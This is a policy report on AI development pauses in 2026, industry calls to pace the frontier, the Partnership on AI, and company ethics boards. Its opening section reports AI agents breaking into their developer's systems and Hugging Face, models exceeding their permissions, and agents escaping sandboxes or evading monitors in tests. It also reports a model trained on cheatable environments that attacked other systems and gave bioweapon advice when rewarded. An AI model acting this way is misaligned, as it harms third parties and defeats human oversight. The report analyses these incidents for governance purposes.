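Both companies paused parts of their work several times in 2026. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Each task, together with its scoring system, is called an RL environment.

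| Start | Company | Reason | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Faulty RL environments | Changes to the environments used for production models | About a month |
| July | OpenAI | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Its models' unauthorised access to real systems | Higher-risk RL environments and outside cybersecurity tests for unreleased models | Several weeks for RL |
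| August | OpenAI | Signs that its Astra model had critical hacking ability | Astra work outside more secure systems | Until each piece of work met the new standard |
| September | OpenAI | A research model's access to the internet | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | Security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's July pause began when it discovered that its agents had compromised its own research systems as well as Hugging Face. It shut down the service that training runs used, then restored it with tighter restrictions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments and monitor more of its training. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary,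 staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, until 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. By this it meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation led to stronger safeguards but not to a long delay, and OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later.

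OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found ways to move between systems and reach the internet, but OpenAI found no route they could easily use without its monitors detecting them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program.

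Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Shelving a finished model probably costs more than pausing an experiment, since the company has already paid for the training and gives up the sales.

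Anthropic's August pause followed three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because an outside tester's system had given them internet access by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained on hold pending human review or a better classifier.

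Anthropic had slowed down in the spring, before any of these incidents. It was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, and some let a model earn a high score by cheating. It froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of those it was using. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

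To find out whether the faulty environments mattered, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when the program grading it would reward that. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave as much. So the spring freeze may well have prevented something worse, although Anthropic thinks cheating in training is only one cause of such behaviour.

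Neither company's tests had given enough warning. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't shown misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing kinds of failure its tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Any company that pledges to pause at a threshold can keep its promise and still stop too late if its tests don't detect the danger.

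### How much restraint the pauses required

The pauses show that a leading developer can slow down without being forced to. Anthropic's spring freeze is better evidence than the summer pauses, because it came before the incidents and took engineers away from products. The November delay is probably the best evidence. Anthropic's own policy requires a delay only when the company has a large enough lead, and it probably didn't have one if the leading American companies are as close as Amodei says. It waited anyway, nine months after dropping the broader pledge. So a company that weakens a written promise won't necessarily behave worse.

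But a developer can pause work on one model without slowing down much overall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing power it allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

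That shift isn't necessarily evasion, since the restrictions were partly meant to move work from a dangerous model to less dangerous ones, and OpenAI published the figures itself. The figures cover only one week and one kind of training, and the July pause had caused a sharp fall in RL overall. Still, someone who wants AI progress itself to slow down would need to limit total computing power, or at least find out where it goes when one project stops.

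The pauses were also short compared with the leads companies can have over each other. A developer two months ahead can stop for two weeks and stay ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with serious incidents that summer, so neither faced an untroubled rival that could use the whole pause to overtake it. Each also had selfish reasons to fix the problem, because a company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

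A harder test would be a pause that outlasted the company's lead, with no recent scandal, while a rival released a better model. None of the summer pauses came close. Anthropic's November delay might if it runs well past six weeks, but Anthropic can end it whenever it judges that it has made enough progress. Developers could also end all the earlier pauses on their own judgement, without any outsider agreeing that it was safe to resume.

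### Calls for a shared pace

Many people inside the companies wanted something more dependable. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a request for the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. The signatories, who included senior executives, weren't asking for an immediate slowdown.

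By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of the AI company Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but it placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". In late August Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace "as soon as possible".

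In a September passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, for example by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents. He adds that this can't excuse recklessness and that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd". His argument gives a developer a reason to keep going even if it dislikes the race, but it is less convincing if the new models are themselves likely to escape control, which OpenAI had just spent the summer trying to prevent.

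Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. He proposed three steps: evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Putting evaluators first makes sense, because companies are unlikely to agree on a pace unless someone can check that the others are keeping to it. It was also the easiest of the three steps to take alone, because a company can let evaluators in without slowing its own research.

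Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on embedded evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, instead pointed to Meta's own delay of a model and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He thinks each company can hold back when it has a reason to, but Anthropic had stopped promising to do that in a close race.

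President Trump opposed the idea more directly. By 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and at the end of the month he promised never to "stifle" AI. His opposition matters because both the letter and Amodei's plan depend on governments.

The companies don't appear to have agreed on a pace since then. The White House accord that six of them signed in September covers internal controls and outside auditors, and the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning hasn't launched.

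## The Partnership on AI: companies and civil society in one organisation

Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016, ten years before the White House accord, and invited some of their critics to join. Fortune (2016) reported that the organisation would do research and recommend best practices on matters such as fairness, transparency and reliability, and that it didn't intend to lobby governments. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, one of the founders, promised a "fiercely independent" nonprofit, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. The companies pledged to fund it for several years but didn't disclose the amount.

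Apple had joined the founding companies by May 2017. Early nonprofit members included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and UNICEF, according to the Partnership on AI. OpenAI also joined as a nonprofit. The research institute Data & Society, which joined that May, hoped that studying technology's effects in practice would suggest better policy and design (Data & Society, 2017). It listed seven themes for the Partnership's work, including "safety-critical AI", fairness and labour, so the founders meant to cover both AI safety and AI ethics.

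### Who runs it and who pays

The Partnership's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, according to its *Transparency and Governance* page. The first full board had six of each. Even if all the company directors voted together, they would need at least one nonprofit director's vote to pass anything. The board also approves every new member, so the nonprofit directors have some say in which other outside organisations join. They wouldn't have that say on a panel that a single company appoints.

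The founding companies have still had considerable influence. Horvitz chaired the board from 2017 until at least 2023, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, and Jerremy Holland of Apple was chair in 2025. Directors don't decide what a project concludes, which protects researchers from a director who dislikes their findings. But directors do approve the overall research strategy, which affects what researchers study. By October 2020 the Partnership had produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power among technology companies, although it had started a project on sharing AI's economic benefits.

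Each member company makes a yearly donation and can't reserve its main donation for a particular programme. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) estimated that each of the 23 company members was paying a low to mid six-figure sum. Companies supplied 53% of the Partnership's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47%, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

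A few hundred thousand dollars is very little to Microsoft, but the Partnership's total revenue in 2024 was only $9.0 million. It had run a deficit in each of the previous five years, and its net assets had fallen from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. Although the rule against earmarking stops a company from paying for a particular conclusion, several companies could still leave at once, and the Partnership could hardly afford that.

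### The guidance on synthetic media

The Partnership's guidance is voluntary. The best-documented example covers synthetic media, meaning realistic images, video or audio generated or altered, usually with AI. The Partnership published it in February 2023, after four years of work on the subject and feedback from more than 100 people and organisations. Ten organisations supported it at launch, including OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe, the BBC and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. Meta and Microsoft joined in June 2023 and Google followed, according to the Partnership's *PAI Announces Google to Join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media*.

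The Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) asks different things of different organisations:

- Companies that build the tools should publish rules for their use and make "best efforts" to embed hidden signals in the output that identify it as synthetic.
- People who make synthetic media should explain how they got consent from anyone depicted, with exceptions for satire and art. They should also disclose that the material is synthetic, especially if viewers would otherwise misunderstand it.
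- Platforms should label synthetic material when they "confidently detect" it, and act promptly on harmful material by labelling it, showing it to fewer people or removing it.

Supporters have only two firm obligations, to take part in the Partnership's discussions and to write a yearly case study on how they apply the guidance. The Partnership said from the start that it wouldn't audit or certify anyone.

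In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) reviewed the first 11 case studies. Synthesia, which makes AI video tools, described blocking harmful videos as customers try to create them, before they reach a social network. The BBC used AI to replace the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, while the Canadian broadcaster CBC decided against using AI to hide a source's identity. Each organisation chose its own subject, and some wrote about general policy rather than a hard decision, although the Partnership pressed them for more detail. Outside readers could therefore see only what each organisation chose to reveal.

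The Partnership's staff could criticise members in print, at least mildly. Leibowicz and Cardona, who both worked there, wrote that OpenAI's ban on generating images of public figures also stifled satire, and they asked OpenAI to be more open about how it had weighed the ban against the loss of satire.

The case studies can't show whether the guidance changed what companies did, because most of the supporters might have done the same things anyway. Independent tests of labelling are a better guide to how platforms behave. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a smaller test in March 2026, in which LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the material, YouTube about half and TikTok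 about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

Indicator's results show that support for the guidance is a poor predictor of good labelling. Pinterest did much better than Instagram, whose owner, Meta, has supported the guidance since 2023. Pinterest was neither a launch supporter nor one of the three large companies that joined later. The guidance asks platforms to label only what they confidently detect, so a platform with weak detection can label very little and still follow it. The results don't measure the guidance's effect, because Indicator was testing the platforms' own promises and nobody ran the same test before 2023.

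The Partnership has a better claim to have helped with the technology behind the labels. A platform can recognise an AI image much more easily if the company that made the image tool has marked the image, so neither the platform nor the toolmaker can solve the problem alone. TikTok and Bumble, a dating app, both made this point in their case studies. The main standard for such marks is C2PA, which attaches signed data about a file's origin. The Partnership's *Progress Through Partnership* timeline credits conversations between members in 2019 with inspiring the coalition that created C2PA.

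OpenAI adopted C2PA for its DALL·E image generator in 2024. By March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube were correctly labelling every test image and video from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. The standard is meant to make this kind of cooperation possible, but the Partnership's account of its own role is hard to check.

### Guidance on releasing models

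In 2023 the Partnership also published guidance on the safe deployment of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build other products on. This guidance is closer to the decisions that matter most for AGI, but its effect is harder to trace. The Partnership followed it in 2025 with a progress report on how developers document their models' effects after release, and NIST, the US standards agency, cited the report. The timeline lists no release that was changed or delayed because of the 2023 guidance.

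It does name two companies that used earlier guidance. In 2022, Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on data enrichment, the human work of labelling and checking data for AI. That year, Meta also cited the Partnership's advice on publishing research when it released its language model OPT-175B. The DeepMind example is more impressive because better treatment of data workers, unlike a citation, can cost money.

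The Partnership has probably had more influence on governments than its founders planned. It held its first policy forum in 2023. In 2025 it contributed to the code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, so some of its voluntary work now supports a law.

### Access Now and Baidu leave

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. It had joined with reservations, arguing in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could only be a first step and needed binding safeguards to back them up.

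In its resignation letter, Access Now said it had learned from other members and valued the chance to meet them. But it saw "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership, and had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought the members disagreed too much to produce anything useful for its work. Access Now wanted to ban facial recognition and other biometric technology that allows mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support a ban.

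In an interview for VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, the Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, answered that changing an industry takes time, that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years, and that companies were already making some "incremental choices" differently. She cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection contest. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved, so that part of her answer cannot be checked.

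On facial recognition, Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact and wasn't always in the best position to take a stance. It had published an educational guide to the technology instead. Its members could hardly have agreed on more, because the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had all led or supported campaigns for bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers. Although the Partnership took no stance on this technology, which its own founders were selling, earlier in 2020 it had opposed an algorithm that the US Bureau of Prisons used to help decide whom to release early.

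Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during the largest protests in US history. Public anger is a likelier cause than anything the Partnership did. As a member, Access Now had no means of stopping the sales. It could argue with the companies, and then leave and publish its reasons.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had left a few months earlier. It joined in October 2018 as the Partnership's first Chinese member (Partnership on AI, 2018). Wired reported its departure in June 2020, amid growing tension between the US and China. Lyons said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021 (quoted in Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, 2020). Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion, so the membership fee can't have been much of a burden, though companies short of money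 do cut small expenses. The 2025 annual report doesn't list Baidu as a partner.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing often add that these companies promote voluntary schemes to delay regulation. Leibowicz and Cardona concede that this "is often true". They reply that governments hadn't produced rules for synthetic media that could keep up with the technology, and that many organisations wanted guidance in the meantime. Lawmakers could later adopt whatever worked. The yearly case study was meant to provide some of the accountability that voluntary schemes usually lack, by giving civil society specific commitments to hold companies to.

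Smaller groups also get a hearing they might not get otherwise. WITNESS used its case study to ask for stronger wording on getting consent from real people whose likeness appears in synthetic media, and Leibowicz and Cardona listed consent among the points that would inform future versions. A group that size would find it much harder to get a response from OpenAI, Google and TikTok separately. But Access Now wanted to change the companies themselves, and they remain free to ignore the document that WITNESS was changing.

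The charge seems fairest where a member would have had to give up revenue, as with facial recognition. It is less convincing on labelling, because a platform benefits when other companies mark their images and needs somewhere to agree with them on how to do it. This fits the argument of Askell and colleagues that companies cooperate more readily when they all gain and none loses much by going first. Safety decisions about AGI often require a company to give something up, for example by delaying a model while a rival releases one. The Partnership's ten-year timeline includes no case of a member delaying or withdrawing a product on its advice.

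### The Partnership in 2026

Membership has continued to grow. The Partnership had 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 24* (2025), and its *Our Partners* page listed 142 in June 2026. The 2025 annual report still lists the ACLU and WITNESS, but not Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation or Human Rights Watch. The Partnership doesn't say why, and they may have left for ordinary reasons.

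Many frontier developers are missing too. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades, only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta appear on the 2025 list. Anthropic doesn't, although Amodei was one of the Partnership's directors in 2017. Even if every member followed the Partnership's guidance, most of the nine would be outside it. Frontier developers have also set up their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which has no civil-society members.

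The Partnership's recent work has moved towards AI agents, with three publications in 2025, including one on detecting agents' failures in real time. It is also trying to find out whether organisations keep their promises, and plans a public Global AI Progress Hub, where they report their actions and results, and a yearly report on whether those actions have had results. A working group that includes people from outside the membership will guide the report's methods. The Hub's entries will still be companies' own accounts, so the report will be much more useful if it names members whose promises produced no results.

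## Ethics boards appointed by companies: DeepMind, Google and Axon

An ethics board appointed by a single company depends on that company far more than the Partnership on AI depends on any one member. The company picks the board's members, sets their terms and can dissolve the board at any time. The members' advice can still change what the company does, mostly when the company gives up little by following it, or when the members might resign in public and the company would suffer for it. The histories of boards at DeepMind, Google and Axon, which makes police equipment, are a reasonable test of that explanation.

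### DeepMind's secret board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, and agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017) that, as far as he knew, Google's offer wasn't the highest. He thought DeepMind had accepted it partly because of the promised board, though he hadn't seen the details of the negotiations.

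On paper, the board may have had far more than an advisory role. According to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would give the board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

Outsiders could not check any of this because DeepMind refused to say who sat on the board or what they discussed. In January 2016 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the board was internal, that it had met, and that its purpose for the time being was largely to educate its own members. Five years later, The Verge wrote that the board's membership and scope had always been unclear.

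DeepMind's managers also spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. Google ended those talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The Verge reported that a different board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's work. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside as head of Google DeepMind, and his successor reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Nobody outside Google seems to know whether the 2014 agreement still applies.

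Secrecy also deprived the board's members of the one sanction any adviser has, resigning in protest, because a member who did so would have had to reveal that they were on the board.

### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind did almost the opposite with its health unit. When it launched DeepMind Health in February 2016, it announced a panel of nine independent reviewers, including the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder behind the unit, said he hadn't known any of them beforehand and had wanted people who would "yell at us".

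The reviewers, who were unpaid at first, signed no secrecy agreement and could speak to the press whenever they wished. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to hire their own experts, and they did not need the company to approve their choices (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). Their only obligation was to publish a report every year.

The most serious question they faced concerned Streams, an app that alerts doctors to patients with acute kidney injury. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test the app. The reviewers commissioned a legal opinion, which found that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf and hadn't breached confidence. Britain's data protection regulator ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the law by handing over the records.

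The panel's opinion was consistent with that ruling, but the panel did little to correct the problem, and a journalist and a regulator did the most important work. The transfer took place before the panel existed. DeepMind and the hospital replaced their original contract in November 2016, after New Scientist had criticised the arrangement. The reviewers also had no authority to examine the hospital, which turned out to be at fault.

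The reviewers had more success on smaller issues. They hired a security firm to examine the app, its code and the data centre, then published the full results. The firm found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity, and a year later the reviewers were satisfied that DeepMind had dealt with them. The reviewers also criticised the company for involving patients too little. By their second report, DeepMind had set up a patient group and held public events, and the reviewers called the change a radical transformation.

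In that second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) considered promises DeepMind Health had made that went beyond what the law required, such as never connecting patient data to Google accounts. The panel asked whether Alphabet, the parent company of both Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to break these promises, and whether a new chief executive would have to keep them. It recommended finding a way to make the promises hold even if the leadership changed or the owners decided otherwise.

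The report came out in June 2018. On 13 November, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018) that the Streams team would join Google. The panel ended, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it had suited a British unit but was unlikely to suit a global one. According to Medical Device Network, Google had no plans to create a similar panel or to publish its contracts with British hospitals as DeepMind had done.

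This fits quite well with the explanation that companies accept measures that demand little of them and resist those that demand a lot. Fixing minor security flaws and holding meetings with patients demand little. A binding limit on what Alphabet could do with its own subsidiary would have demanded much more, and Alphabet never accepted one. It did not have to overrule the reviewers on this, because the reorganisation removed what they were reviewing.

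Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who chaired the panel, called it an excellent experiment with mixed results. His *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* also describes a drawback of the reviewers' freedom to publish anything they learned. DeepMind could tell them about its own work, but they couldn't hear about plans at Alphabet that required a secrecy agreement, including the decisions most likely to affect them. An evaluator inside a frontier developer faces the same trade-off, and usually has to accept some secrecy in return for access.

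The panel was also becoming a little less independent before it closed. In 2018 the reviewers agreed to take £6,157 a year each, which they had proposed themselves because their workload was growing. They also agreed to give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the yearly report, and DeepMind's head of applied AI got the final say on new reviewers. Each of these terms is reasonable enough, and unpaid work tends to exclude people who can't afford it. But a company that wanted a gentler panel could have used its final say on appointments to reject its harshest critics.

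### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its own board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019. It was to have eight members and meet four times that year. According to SF Magazine, the members included a philosopher of digital ethics, a behavioural economist and specialists in computing and engineering. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) reported that Google hoped their advice would help it avoid scandals, lawsuits and staff protests. Google staff had recently revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

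The eighth member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter asking the company to remove her over views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council. Google then abolished it, saying it couldn't work as intended "in the current environment", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*.

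Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that Google cancelled the council on Thursday, 4 April. The council had lasted nine days, although some outlets counted ten, and never held any of its planned meetings.

The council gave no advice, so its history can't show whether Google would have followed any. It does show how much depends on who chooses the members. There is a fair argument for including conservatives on a panel that advises on behalf of the public, since much of the public is conservative. The employees also had a fair argument, because some of them belonged to groups they thought James wanted to treat worse. But Google had picked every member itself, so neither side could point to a selection process that both had accepted.

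Google's own staff had the real influence over it in this episode. Acquisti's resignation alone would probably have been a minor embarrassment, but thousands of angry engineers were a bigger problem because Google competes for engineers. Their pressure ended the council but didn't change Google's products. This shows that embarrassing a company doesn't necessarily make it more cautious, since getting rid of its advisers is sometimes the easiest response.

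### Axon and face recognition

Axon's board operated for four years, so there is more evidence to judge it by. Axon makes Tasers and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. When it launched its AI ethics board in April 2018, more than 40 civil rights and technology groups immediately wrote to the members, as Segarra (2018) reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*. In the letter, which EFF (2018) published, the groups asked the board to declare some products unethical in all circumstances, starting with real-time face recognition on body cameras.

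The members took a year to report, and their answer was more cautious than the groups had wanted. They concluded in June 2019 that face recognition wasn't yet reliable enough for body cameras, and they were particularly worried that it worked less well for some races and genders than for others. They asked Axon not to develop products that match faces to names, and Axon agreed. They left open whether such products could ever be justified, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*. (The Policing Project, at New York University's law school, staffed the board.)

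Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, promised only that the company wouldn't sell face matching on its cameras "at this time", in a statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. But he said in an interview that without the board, Axon might have gone ahead before it understood what could go wrong. His comment is unusually direct evidence that the board's advice made a difference, although he had an obvious reason to praise a board he had created.

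The advice was also easy to follow. Axon had no income from face matching to lose, and Smith mentioned technical limits to using it on body cameras. A sensible company would probably refuse to sell a product that doesn't work well yet and that dozens of campaign groups are attacking, even without a board's advice.

Axon's restraint lasted about six years, until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of roughly 7,000 people. The test may be consistent with the board's 2019 advice, since the board objected mainly that the technology was unreliable, and it has since improved. But somebody independent should have judged whether it had improved enough, and most of the people who had set that condition had left the board by then.

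### The Taser drone

They left because of a plan for a drone carrying a Taser. In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use the drone only when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The members voted 8–4 against it. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also listed the controls a responsible trial would need, and had started writing a public report.

On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to install Taser drones in schools and other public places and connect them to cameras with live surveillance. If the Taser failed, the drone could ram the attacker, according to Fortune (2022). The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told WIRED that Axon had never asked the board about schools. He also said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without the consultation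 that the board's operating principles required, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

Nine of the twelve members announced their resignations on 6 June. One was Miles Brundage, who had argued with Askell and Hadfield in 2019 that AI companies should cooperate on safety. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time Axon had broken its commitment to consult them, after they had warned it for years against constant real-time surveillance.

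If all twelve members took part in the earlier vote, as seems likely from the numbers, at least one of the nine who resigned had supported the small trial. So members who had disagreed about the drone resigned over the same complaint, that Axon had treated the board as if it existed only for appearances.

Axon then stopped the project. ADN America (2022) dates the announcement to Sunday 5 June, a day before the members published their statement, while the Associated Press dates it to the Monday. Only the week before, Smith had rejected the board's objections in an interview and said he was going ahead, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

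Axon went far beyond the plan that the members had rejected in an 8–4 vote, but nine resignations seem to have stopped the larger plan within days. Other people were also attacking it, so it is hard to say how much the resignations added. Smith had also said that a Taser drone might still be years away, according to WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*, so Axon wasn't giving up anything it could sell that summer. Axon remained interested in drones, and by September 2023 it had bought a company that makes them for the military.

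### Resignation as a sanction

Public resignation worked better at Axon than it did at Google or could have at DeepMind, and the differences suggest what it needs to work. The public has to know who the board members are. The members have to learn about a plan early enough to object, which Axon's members barely did. They also need a reason to leave that outsiders can understand, and a broken promise to consult is easier to explain than a technical dispute. Finally, the company has to depend on people who will care about the resignations. Axon sells to police departments that answer to city councils, and those sales could become harder when nine experts in policing and civil liberties say they have lost faith in the company.

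Members also lose access and influence when they resign, as Axon's advisers did. While they were on the board, they could see what a police supplier was planning, warn the public and give lawmakers ideas. They credited their advice with getting Axon to withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media, and to support legislation on licence plate readers. The threat of resignation is also much less useful the second time, because a company that has already lost its critics can replace them with people who are less likely to leave.

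The threat would probably be even weaker at a frontier developer. The Taser drone was one speculative product among Axon's many products, and no rival was about to install similar drones in schools. A new frontier model may account for most of a developer's future income, with competitors only a few months behind. An ethics board could hardly embarrass a developer enough to outweigh those incentives unless customers, employees or regulators joined in.

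Explaining companies' responses to advice by what they had at stake also has a weakness, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a company had little at stake when it followed advice and a lot when it didn't. A better test would be a case in which a board told a company to withdraw a profitable product and the company did so without pressure from a scandal. Neither DeepMind's reviewers nor Axon's board produced such a case. The closest was the social media tool, which was new when Axon withdrew it.

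### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

Developers still appoint panels, but now tend to seek their advice on a particular subject. OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. The council's eight members study subjects such as child development, mental health and the effects of technology on young people. They advise OpenAI on what healthy chatbot use is and how the chatbot should respond in difficult situations. OpenAI also consults a separate network of doctors.

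When OpenAI announced the council, it said it remained responsible for its own decisions. The members therefore can't veto a release, and they don't advise on whether OpenAI should train a more powerful model. Their job is narrower than the one Google gave its council in 2019, and probably more useful. Eight people who meet four times a year can't say much about everything Google does with AI, but a psychologist can tell an engineer something specific about how a distressed 15-year-old reads a reply.

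A narrow panel may also have more leverage than it seems. OpenAI is facing lawsuits over the same harms that the council studies, and a child development expert who resigned in protest could make a persuasive witness. But this leverage doesn't extend beyond the panel's subject. If its members objected to a model's hacking ability, OpenAI could reasonably answer that they weren't experts in hacking.

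Companies decide how much power a board has when they set it up. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* covers these choices for AI developers, including whether the board's decisions should bind the company. The best-known board with some binding power is Meta's Oversight Board, which deals with social media rather than AI development and has taken cases since 2020. Meta has promised to follow the board's rulings on whether a post should stay up, unless doing so would break the law. Meta funds the board through a trust, initially of $130 million, so it can't punish an unwelcome decision by immediately cutting the board's budget.

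In May 2021, the board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but ruled that the company couldn't leave the suspension indefinite because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty. Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

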